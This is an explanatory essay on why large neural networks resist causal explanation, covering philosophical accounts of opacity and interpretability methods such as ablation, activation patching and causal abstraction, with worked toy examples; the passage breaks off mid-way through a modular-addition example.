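# Opacity of neural networks: why large models resist causal explanation and what can be controlled without one

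## What can be seen inside a neural network, and in what sense it stays opaque

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using adjustable values set by a training procedure. Some networks label photographs or suggest medical diagnoses. The most familiar are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but for large networks nobody can fully explain why a given input leads to a given output. Engineers and philosophers of science call this opacity.

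In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares working with language models to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed and get a plant without knowing how it works. This raises the practical questions of whether anyone can explain a network's behaviour causally, by showing which internal parts produce it and how changing them would affect it, and how much people can control the network in the meantime. Both questions depend on what "opaque" means, which is hard to define without knowing something about the network's parts.

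### The working parts

The basic unit is the neuron, which is small enough to work out by hand. Take one with three inputs. It multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products together with one more constant, and outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

If the three multipliers are 0.5, −1 and 2, and the constant b is −4, then the inputs 2, 1 and 3 give a sum of 1 − 1 + 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. If the third input is 1 instead of 3, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The multipliers and the constant are parameters, which researchers also call weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how strongly one part of the network acts on another. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, numbers that the network computes for a particular input. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change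 with every input.

Much of the difficulty in explaining a neural network starts with the cut-off at zero. With the inputs 2, 1 and 3, raising the first input by 1 raises the output by 0.5. With the inputs 2, 1 and 1, the same change moves the sum from −2 to −1.5, and the output stays at 0. The effect of the 0.5 weight therefore depends on the other inputs. Without the cut-off or some other nonlinearity, any stack of neurons would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum, which would be easy to interpret but of limited use.

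A language model combines many neurons with other kinds of components in a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one token to another. For a given token, a head computes a score for that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, averages information from those tokens in these proportions, and adds the result to the given token's stream. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a head could in this way bring to the last token the information that the subject is plural, which helps in predicting "are". The other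 part is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). It processes each token's vector separately through many neurons of roughly the type worked out above and adds its output to the same stream. If x is a token's vector, then one layer, apart from some rescaling, does this:

x ← x + output of the attention heads

x ← x + output of the MLP layer

After dozens of such layers the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

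Training needs a measure of error, the loss. In next-word prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: 0 if the model was certain of it, 0.69 if it gave it a half, 1.39 if it gave it a quarter. The parameters start out random. After each attempt a separate algorithm works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

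new w = w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η is a small step size, and the fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with w. According to Quanta Magazine, the model makes trillions of prediction attempts. Companies usually then train the model for other objectives, such as human ratings of its answers, through similar small adjustments.

Programmers do not write a rule for matching verbs to subjects. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final values of the parameters. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they therefore do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. He also considers this the strength of the method, because training often finds subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

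### Two senses of "black box"

Someone with a network on their own machine can print all its parameters, run a prompt, and record the activation of every component at every token. Quanta Magazine compares this record to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but notes that the numbers do not amount to an explanation and are little help in predicting the response to a new prompt.

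*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the study of neural networks is unusual among sciences. A physicist's mathematical model may misdescribe the material object it represents, whereas a neural network is itself the mathematics and code that researchers study. When they fail to predict its behavior, it is mainly because the mathematics is too hard to understand.

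People call a system a "black box" either because they cannot inspect its internals or because they can inspect them but cannot explain them. A customer who uses a language model through a web interface sees only the input and output text, because the weights are on a company's servers. The company's engineers can inspect the weights but still lack an explanation of how the model works. They can also change a parameter or an activation and observe the effect, which is how researchers test a proposed explanation.

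A system can also be secret without being too complex to understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine it, but its documentation indicates that they could understand it if it were published. Publishing a large language model's weights would give outsiders the access its engineers already have, but they would face the same difficulty understanding it.

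In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Disclosure can remedy secrecy and education can remedy illiteracy, but neither does much about the opacity that comes from scale and complexity. Burrell traced this third kind to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and human reasoning. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* singles it out because it troubles even skilled people who built the system and have full access to it.

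### What exactly someone fails to know

Much of this literature starts from a definition written for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

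On this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, so the same program can be opaque to its buyer and clear to its author, and it can stop being opaque. One unknown element is enough to make a program opaque, so nearly every program of practical size is opaque to nearly everybody. Humphreys remarks that readers can define "partially" and "fully" opaque for themselves if they want to.

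This definition depends mostly on the word "relevant", and Humphreys says only that what is relevant depends on the kind of process; one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. For Zednik, a relevant element is something the agent knows and can cite to explain another element or the system's output. In a system that scores loan applications, the bank teller needs to know what the fields for income and date of birth mean, while the engineer needs to know the variables that lie between those fields and the score. For many purposes the parameters may be the wrong elements to look at, since networks often represent abstract properties of their input that do not correspond to any single parameter. A person could then know every weight and still know hardly anything that explains the output. Humphreys quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg,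 that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is unclear how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

Whether a large network is *essentially* opaque is harder to settle. Humphreys holds that most simulations are, because their computations are too fast and too intricate for people, even working in teams, to retrace or grasp. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant, since a person can read the logs afterwards, and that the obstacle is length, because checking some programs line by line would take more than a lifetime. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools would make fewer things impossible. Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate, which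 favours Zednik's reading. The length of the step-by-step computation is therefore weak evidence that the opacity is permanent. Showing that it is permanent would require an argument that no shorter description of the same behaviour exists, and nobody has given such an argument for language models in general.

Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter and more concrete test, which Creel quotes. A model is simulatable if a human can take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A person can do this for the three-input neuron in under a minute. Creel objects that a person learns little about a system by following one path through it. On that path, the program might stop at once with an error message. Even a person who followed every path might not see how the steps combine, or how much any one of them contributed to the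 result.

Her own proposal divides transparency by what a person knows:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns input into output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Being able to read the code does not suffice.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

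Creel argues that each kind of opacity can occur without the others, and gives examples from science. Climate models accumulate local software fixes with no theoretical motivation, until nobody can state the algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists found coding errors in two standard software packages only when they ran the same model in both and compared the results. Cosmic rays flip bits in computer memory on balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the source code would not reveal these faults.

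Creel's view of neural networks is more qualified than the phrase "black box" suggests. For a smaller network, someone with the weights and the input image could trace each neuron's response and predict the classification, and in that sense would know how the code works. They still could not say why the network classified the image correctly or what each neuron contributed, so the network lacks functional transparency. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply her scheme more strictly. They reason that if nobody knows which algorithm a trained network carries out, nobody knows how the code realises it either. That seems right on Creel's definition of structural transparency, but it fits poorly with her claim that the three forms of transparency are fully independent.

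### A short recipe and a long product

A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and a person can understand either without the other. Florian Boge drew a distinction along these lines in 2022, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as opacity about *how* a deep neural network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. The second kind has no real counterpart in an ordinary simulation, because scientists write down the equations before the computer solves them.

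Duede and Davey describe the training procedure as transparent, both as an algorithm and in code. It minimises a loss by repeated small updates to the weights, public repositories hold well-kept implementations, and students in a first course often write their own. They consider the trained network opaque, and attribute this to its very large number of dimensions, its nonlinearity (an activation function's bend at zero is a simple example), and the partly random process of error correction that sets its weights without a person directing it.

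Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that a trained neural network is much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its finished connections. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, millions of weights hold what it has learned about them. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists might do better to look for the rules of learning and development than to catalogue the resulting circuits.

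The contrast holds for the training rule, but the network also depends on the training data, which is not short. The same code run on different texts produces a different network. Humans also cannot follow the computations of training in reasonable time, any more than those of the finished network, a point for which Doboszewski and Elder cite Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz. Knowing the code and the data lets someone explain why training tends to lower the loss, but it does not tell them why the model gave a particular answer to a particular question, which is usually what they wanted to know.

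A computation can be too long for a person to check even when its method is understood. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by having a supercomputer check 1,834 graphs over more than a month. No human can survey the result step by step, so it fails Lipton's test. Yet Duede and Davey count the program as transparent, because it was doing what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, and at any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was checking and how. Suppose instead that a mathematician trains a network to sort graphs into those that can be coloured with four colours and those that can't, and that the network has never made a mistake. It judges all 1,834 graphs to be four-colourable in about a minute. The mathematician may be able to say which graph the network is working on, but not how it is judging the graph.

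### The definitions applied to three systems

Suppose a company sells access to a scoring formula with three inputs, and keeps the formula secret:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 4

This model is opaque to the customer in Humphreys's sense, and the cause is secrecy, in Burrell's sense. It is not essentially opaque, because a customer who knows that the formula is linear can recover it with four queries. Setting all inputs to zero returns 4, the constant. Setting each input to 1 in turn, with the others at zero, returns 6, 3 and 4.5, and subtracting 4 from each gives the three coefficients. The customer can then simulate the model in Lipton's sense and knows its algorithm in Creel's, without having seen inside it. A customer who didn't know that the formula is linear could query the model for a week and still be unable to rule out other formulas that fit every answer.

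Nothing is secret in an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published the weights for download) with a trillion parameters, yet even specialists find it opaque. It fails Lipton's test by a wide margin. A person doing one multiplication per parameter, at one per second, would need about 31,700 years to produce a single token. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but even a thirtieth of the work would take over a thousand years. On Creel's scheme, run transparency is within reach, since the user can record the hardware, the input and every activation. The code that executes the network is short and readable, but the learned algorithm remains unknown. Whether the model is essentially opaque depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the single multiplications, no unaided person will ever know them all. Researchers may be able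 to find larger units, such as represented properties of the text and the steps that combine them, but how many they can find is an open empirical question. Parameter count is one cause of the opacity, though the four-colour program shows that a very long computation can have a well-understood method.

The third system is a compiled program without its source code. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into machine instructions, and usually drops the comments, most of the names and much of the visible structure. Someone who buys the program has every instruction, just as someone who downloads a language model has every weight, and at first understands about as little. The program may be perfectly clear to the programmers who kept the source. It is opaque to the buyer partly because the source is secret and partly because the buyer lacks the skill to read the instructions.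 Skilled reverse engineers overcome this by working back from the instructions to the procedures, and they often recognise familiar pieces, such as a sorting routine or a known method of encryption.

Reverse engineering a trained network is only partly like reverse engineering a compiled program. Somebody wrote the program's source code for a purpose, and the reverse engineer tries to recover both the code and the purpose. Nobody wrote such a text for the network, so there is no author to ask, and its procedures may not divide into parts that a programmer would recognise. Code written by people can also be unclear, as Creel's patched climate models show. A network may have an algorithm that people could state but have not yet found, or its behaviour may have no description much simpler than the weights themselves. None of the definitions settles in advance which is the case.

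### Using a network that nobody understands

Scientists still use opaque networks, and Duede (2022) argues that they are often right to. He thinks philosophers have been pessimistic because they looked at networks in isolation from how researchers use them. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where someone comes upon an idea, and the context of justification, where someone shows that it is true. Researchers can use a network whose logic is unintelligible to discover an idea, then justify the idea by other means.

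One of his cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, and its success made them suspect a connection that nobody had noticed. They narrowed down which properties mattered, formulated a conjecture and proved a theorem. Their proof justifies the theorem, so the network's opacity doesn't make the result any less certain.

Duede and Davey extend this idea to a network that outputs a proof too long for any human to read. If a transparent proof-checker, a program that mechanises the ordinary human checking of proofs, accepts the proof, they hold that mathematicians know the result on purely rational grounds, even though the process that produced it is completely opaque to them. They do not extend this to a network with a good track record but no checker. Such a network is like a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody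 can follow. Its many correct answers are evidence that it is reliable and a reason to believe the next answer, but they do not provide mathematical knowledge.

Outside mathematics, that lesser standard is often the only one available. Some philosophers hold that it is enough, because a process that mostly yields trustworthy results justifies belief in them, whether or not anyone understands the process. Doboszewski and Elder defend a conditional version of this view for black hole imaging, where data arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them (the famous 2019 image used observations from 2017). They would accept machine-learning methods only where other methods can independently check the results, and where such checks exist they see little need for the network to be interpretable. They worry more about simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole in our own galaxy. These simulations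 are themselves opaque and feed into some of the networks, so a check that relied on the same simulations would provide little assurance.

How far this applies depends on what a user can check. Creel stresses that there is often no way to verify a computation's results from outside it, and that transparency is then one of the few ways to catch an error. She describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who are considering using deep networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million events a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but about a hundred. Physicists can examine the saved events by other means, but the rejected ones are lost, along with the evidence of any systematic error in the network's choices. They can set aside a random sample of unsorted collisions and compare the network's choices with their own, which gives a fair estimate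 of the ordinary error rate. But such a sample is unlikely to contain the very rare events that the experiment was built to find. To check how the network handles those, they would have to know what it responds to.

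## What counts as a causal explanation of a network

Suppose an engineer records every multiplication and addition that a language model performs to produce one token. This log is a complete causal record, because the engineer can use it to calculate how changing any number would affect every later number and the token. Yet someone who read the whole log would still have little idea why the model produced that token. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the strange paradox of the field, which tries to explain neural networks by their internal mechanisms.

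### Causes as handles

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation suits networks well because it ties causes to experiments. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. For example, falling air pressure both moves a barometer's dial and brings a storm, so the dial and the storm are correlated. But if an experimenter sets the dial with a randomising device, the correlation disappears, which shows that the dial does not cause storms.

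The change must also affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Patients who take a useless pill may recover because being treated helps them, in which case their recovery is not evidence that the drug works. Philosophers call a change that meets this condition an intervention. Doctors and economists work hard to approximate one. In a neural network, intervening takes little effort because a researcher can overwrite a single activation in the middle of a run and leave everything that does not depend on it unchanged.

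Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A generalisation can do this only if it is invariant, which Woodward defines as continuing to hold under interventions. The generalisation that a storm follows a falling barometer predicts storms reasonably well, but it fails when someone lowers the barometer reading by hand.

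The engineer's log does rather well by this standard alone. With the log and the weights, the engineer can answer any what-if question by changing a number and rerunning the rest. But the engineer learns each answer separately and could not have predicted any of them. The log doesn't provide a description with far fewer variables, each standing for something a person can recognise, from which that person could predict the result of a new intervention. Brevity alone isn't enough, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

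### Ablation and patching by hand

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how researchers look for such variables. It controls a stairwell lamp with two switches, and the lamp should be lit when exactly one switch is up. Each input is 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = a − 2b

The lamp is lit if the output is above 0.5.

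| Switches up | a | b | Output | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | lit |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

Ablation means removing a component to see what depends on it. The researcher runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same input but replaces the component's output, usually with zero, before the later steps run. With both switches up, setting b to 0 gives an output of 2, and the lamp wrongly lights. With one switch up, this changes nothing because b is already 0.

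The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Some researchers use the component's average instead of zero because zero may be an unusual value for it. Over the four possible switch settings, b averages 0.25. If b is set to 0.25 when one switch is up, the output falls from 1 to exactly 0.5. The lamp needs more than 0.5 to stay on, so it wrongly goes off. Zero-ablation doesn't change the output in this case. Neither result is a mistake, because zero-ablation and average-ablation test different changes to b.

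Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. Let the base run have one switch up, so that a = 1, b = 0 and the lamp is lit. Let the source run have both switches up, so that b = 1. The researcher repeats the base run but copies in b from the source run:

output = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1

The lamp goes off. Copying in a instead of b gives 2 − 0 = 2, and the lamp stays lit. So on this input, b carries the information that switches the lamp off when both switches are up. Ablating b on the same input would have had no effect.

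### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching one neuron gives one causal fact. To explain the network, a researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether its variables behave like parts of the network. Suppose that in the proposed algorithm, P is true if at least one switch is up, Q is true if both are up, and the lamp is lit if P is true and Q is false. The researcher then maps these variables to the network by treating P as true when a is above 0 and Q as true when b is above 0.

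The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, copies the value of Q from the algorithm's source run into its base run, does the same with b in the network, and compares the answers. The lamp network and the algorithm give the same answer for all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs. They also do so when the researcher copies P and a instead of Q and b.

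A rival proposal is that the network counts the switches that are up and lights the lamp if the count is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer for every setting of the switches, and neuron a looks just like the count. But when the researcher copies a from a run with both switches up into a run with one up, the algorithm's count becomes 2 and its lamp goes off, while the network's lamp stays lit. The two disagree on five of the sixteen pairs of runs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree, here 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent.

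The general idea is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states so that intervening on one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. In practice, researchers test only interventions that set states to values some input can produce. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2019 definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to machine learning.

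In larger networks, a variable is seldom stored in one neuron. A layer might store "both up" as the difference between two neurons, and patching either one would also disturb other information. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, therefore first applies a reversible map to the whole layer, such as a rotation that turns this difference into a single coordinate. It then swaps that coordinate between runs and reverses the map. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible.

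Researchers often start from a circuit instead, a subset of the network's components and connections that they believe carries out one behaviour. They ablate everything outside it and count how often the answer changes. In the lamp network, neuron a alone gets one of the four switch settings wrong, while a and b together get none wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed explanation reproduces what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. The counting algorithm, mapped to neuron a, has only behavioural faithfulness.

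A good circuit should also be complete, meaning that it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal, meaning that it includes no others. To test completeness, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that both then behave alike. To test minimality, they check that removing each component affects the behaviour in at least some cases, even if only after other components have been removed. How closely the results must agree depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing how a critical system will behave requires more precision than nudging a model's behaviour.

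### The methods tried on a known machine

We can check these methods only on a system we already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. Logic gates made of transistors do the adding.

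Another team had dissolved the casing off such chips and photographed the silicon under a microscope. From the photographs they reconstructed all 3,510 transistors of the main type and their wiring, in enough detail to simulate the chip running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the "behaviours" of an animal. They could record everything, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

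In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by leaving it permanently switched on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. (These published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude from the last figure that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game may need a particular function at start-up when another does not.

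Purely observational methods did no better. Some transistors switched at rates closely tied to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though they had no direct part in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring influence from timing correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but missed influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and identified the chip's clock and read-write signal. Both are real variables, but finding them did not reveal how the chip processes information.

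In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a similar case, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. She is right but still does not know how a video card works.

This is strong evidence against inferring function from single lesions, and weaker evidence against interpretability research as a whole. Jonas and Kording never copied a transistor's state from one game into another or tested a proposed algorithm against the chip. They say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They also thought they would have learned far more from lesions if they had controlled which code the chip was executing. Interpretability researchers try to do something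 similar by choosing pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Coming up with the hypotheses is a harder problem, and patching does not solve it.

### When another part takes over

A lesion that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because the part may be idle or something else may be doing its work. Jonas and Kording mention that intact brain regions can take over from damaged ones. Researchers have observed a version of this, called self-repair, in language models. When they ablate one attention head, heads in later layers sometimes do more of the same work. The later components respond to the altered activations within the same run, without relearning.

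One more neuron gives the lamp network this property. It sits in a later layer and reads the two switches as well as b:

c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1 − b)

output = a − 2b − 2c

Normally c is 0 for every setting of the switches, because b accounts for the case where both are up. If we ablate b with both switches up, c rises to 1, the output is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, and the lamp correctly stays off. Ablating c alone changes nothing either. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both makes the lamp light when both switches are up, which is an error.

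The completeness test detects this. The circuit made of a and b is faithful on all four settings. But when b is removed from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit gives 2 with both switches up while the network gives 0, so something outside the circuit must be contributing. Patching can detect it too, depending on the direction. Copying b = 1 into a run with one switch up still turns the lamp off, because c compensates for a missing b but not for a surplus one. Copying b = 0 into a run with both switches up has no visible effect. In a model with thousands of components, researchers can't try every combination of removals, so they may miss a backup that only two or three joint ablations would expose.

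### Many explanations that all pass

So far, the account of the lamp network with P and Q has done better in the tests than the counting account, but that result depended on tying the count to neuron a. If we instead tie the count to a and b together, in the original two-neuron network, every interchange intervention copies the whole hidden layer. The network and the counting algorithm then both give the source run's answer. They agree on all sixteen pairs, so the counting algorithm now passes too.

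*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats a mechanistic explanation as having two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. It fixes the behaviour to explain and the tests an explanation must pass, and counts two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. If the tests are enough to identify the explanation, only one candidate should pass them.

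Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, the same function as the lamp. It is small enough for a computer to list all its circuits, and they found 85 that reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that are consistent with the activations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that match them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

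As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

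These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. The whole network counts as a perfect circuit, so some of the 85 circuits are just others with unnecessary parts added. The test for the 45,543 readings was also weaker than the test for the 159 mappings, because the readings only had to fit the circuit's ordinary runs, not hold under swaps between runs. Still, two perfect algorithms are enough to refute the claim that the tests always single out one. No one knows whether language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

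### Maps that can fit anything

The result of Sutter and colleagues concerns the map between network and algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction does not require that map to be simple, and they proved what follows if it can be as complicated as one likes. Their theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
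- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

It follows that any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, in the sense researchers use in practice. Roughly, each input produces a distinct pattern in each layer, so a complicated enough map can treat every pattern as a separate case. The map can be chosen so that, after any swap, reversing it gives a pattern that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data.

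Their experiments suggest that training can find a map close to the one the theorem describes. In one task, a model completes a sentence about one person giving something to another, and the correct completion is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names occur. They tested it on the Pythia family of open language models, using a small reversible neural network as the map. The algorithm and the model agreed 100 per cent of the time even when the model had random weights and could not do the task. Models with random weights violate the theorem's last premise, so the theorem does not predict this result. The structure that made them match the algorithm can only have come from training the map.

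More flexible maps also removed a difference between layers that simpler maps had found. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. Rotations, the simpler maps, matched the algorithm well in the network's early layers but poorly in its third, which seemed to show where the computation happens. With the more flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

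### How to narrow the field

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store information along straight directions in activation space. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, agreement under rotations rose roughly in step with the model's skill and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should if the method measures the model. They find this suggestive but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may partly learn the task. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and rotations could miss these.

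Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their small networks, and they ask why a quite different candidate should be dismissed for having one more node. Researchers had earlier debated the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a property, and never settled it. A researcher can at least run the same procedure on a randomly initialised network. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score is not evidence of what that network learned.

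Requiring success on new inputs works better, provided that they vary something that should not matter if the explanation is correct. On the names task, the flexible maps did well on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, agreement dropped to a low level. An algorithm that tracks only the order of two names should work for any names, so changing them should not have lowered agreement.

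One can also deny that having several valid explanations is a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that an explanation need only be good enough for prediction and control. Woodward's standard adds a way to choose between explanations. If two accounts of a network predict different results for some intervention, a researcher can carry it out and see which one fails. If one account makes predictions where the other makes none, it explains more. The counting account of the lamp, which is tied to the whole hidden layer, implies nothing about patching b alone. The account with P and Q correctly predicts the result, which is a good reason to prefer it, though both score 100 per cent on their own tests.

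### Explanatory optimism

All these remedies assume that a network has an explanation that is short enough for people to grasp and in terms they understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that a network that generalises to new data must have learned regularities, and that its internal computations therefore already contain an explanation of its answers, which researchers can try to extract. Some small networks support the idea. For example, people can state the algorithm used by a network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face). But a network might also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no amount of effort or translation would make comprehensible to humans.

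The strong form of the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good tools. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict both forms to minds within some class of explanatory complexity, which they do not define. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they offer no arguments for either form and call on others to prove or refute them. The weak form cannot yet be tested because nobody has settled how to measure the share of a network's behaviour that an explanation covers.

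## Small networks that have been explained step by step

The standard example of a network that people can explain is a small transformer that does modular addition. To add modulo 113, one adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this and worked out its method from the weights. Later work supports the beginning and end of their account, but researchers disagree about the middle.

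### The network and its training

The input has three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. At the equals sign the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, which researchers call a logit, and the highest score wins. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and each token's vector contains 128 numbers. The parameter count follows from these sizes:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
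|---|---|---|
| Token vectors (113 numbers and the equals sign) | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position vectors | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention (four matrices in each of four heads) | 16 × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Weights into the neurons, plus one constant each | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| Weights out of the neurons, plus one constant for each number in the vector | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Output scores | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
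| Total | | 226,688 |

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the network has about 18 parameters for each, so it could easily memorise the answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs. Within about 1,400 passes through this data, it had memorised those answers but still failed on the other pairs. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers can't account for success on pairs the network never trained on, so it must have learned a general method.

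### The algorithm by hand

The method places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. Going all the way round leads back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 113. The network does this at several speeds, or frequencies. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns by the angle w = 2πk/113. The network looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

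cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c it then computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

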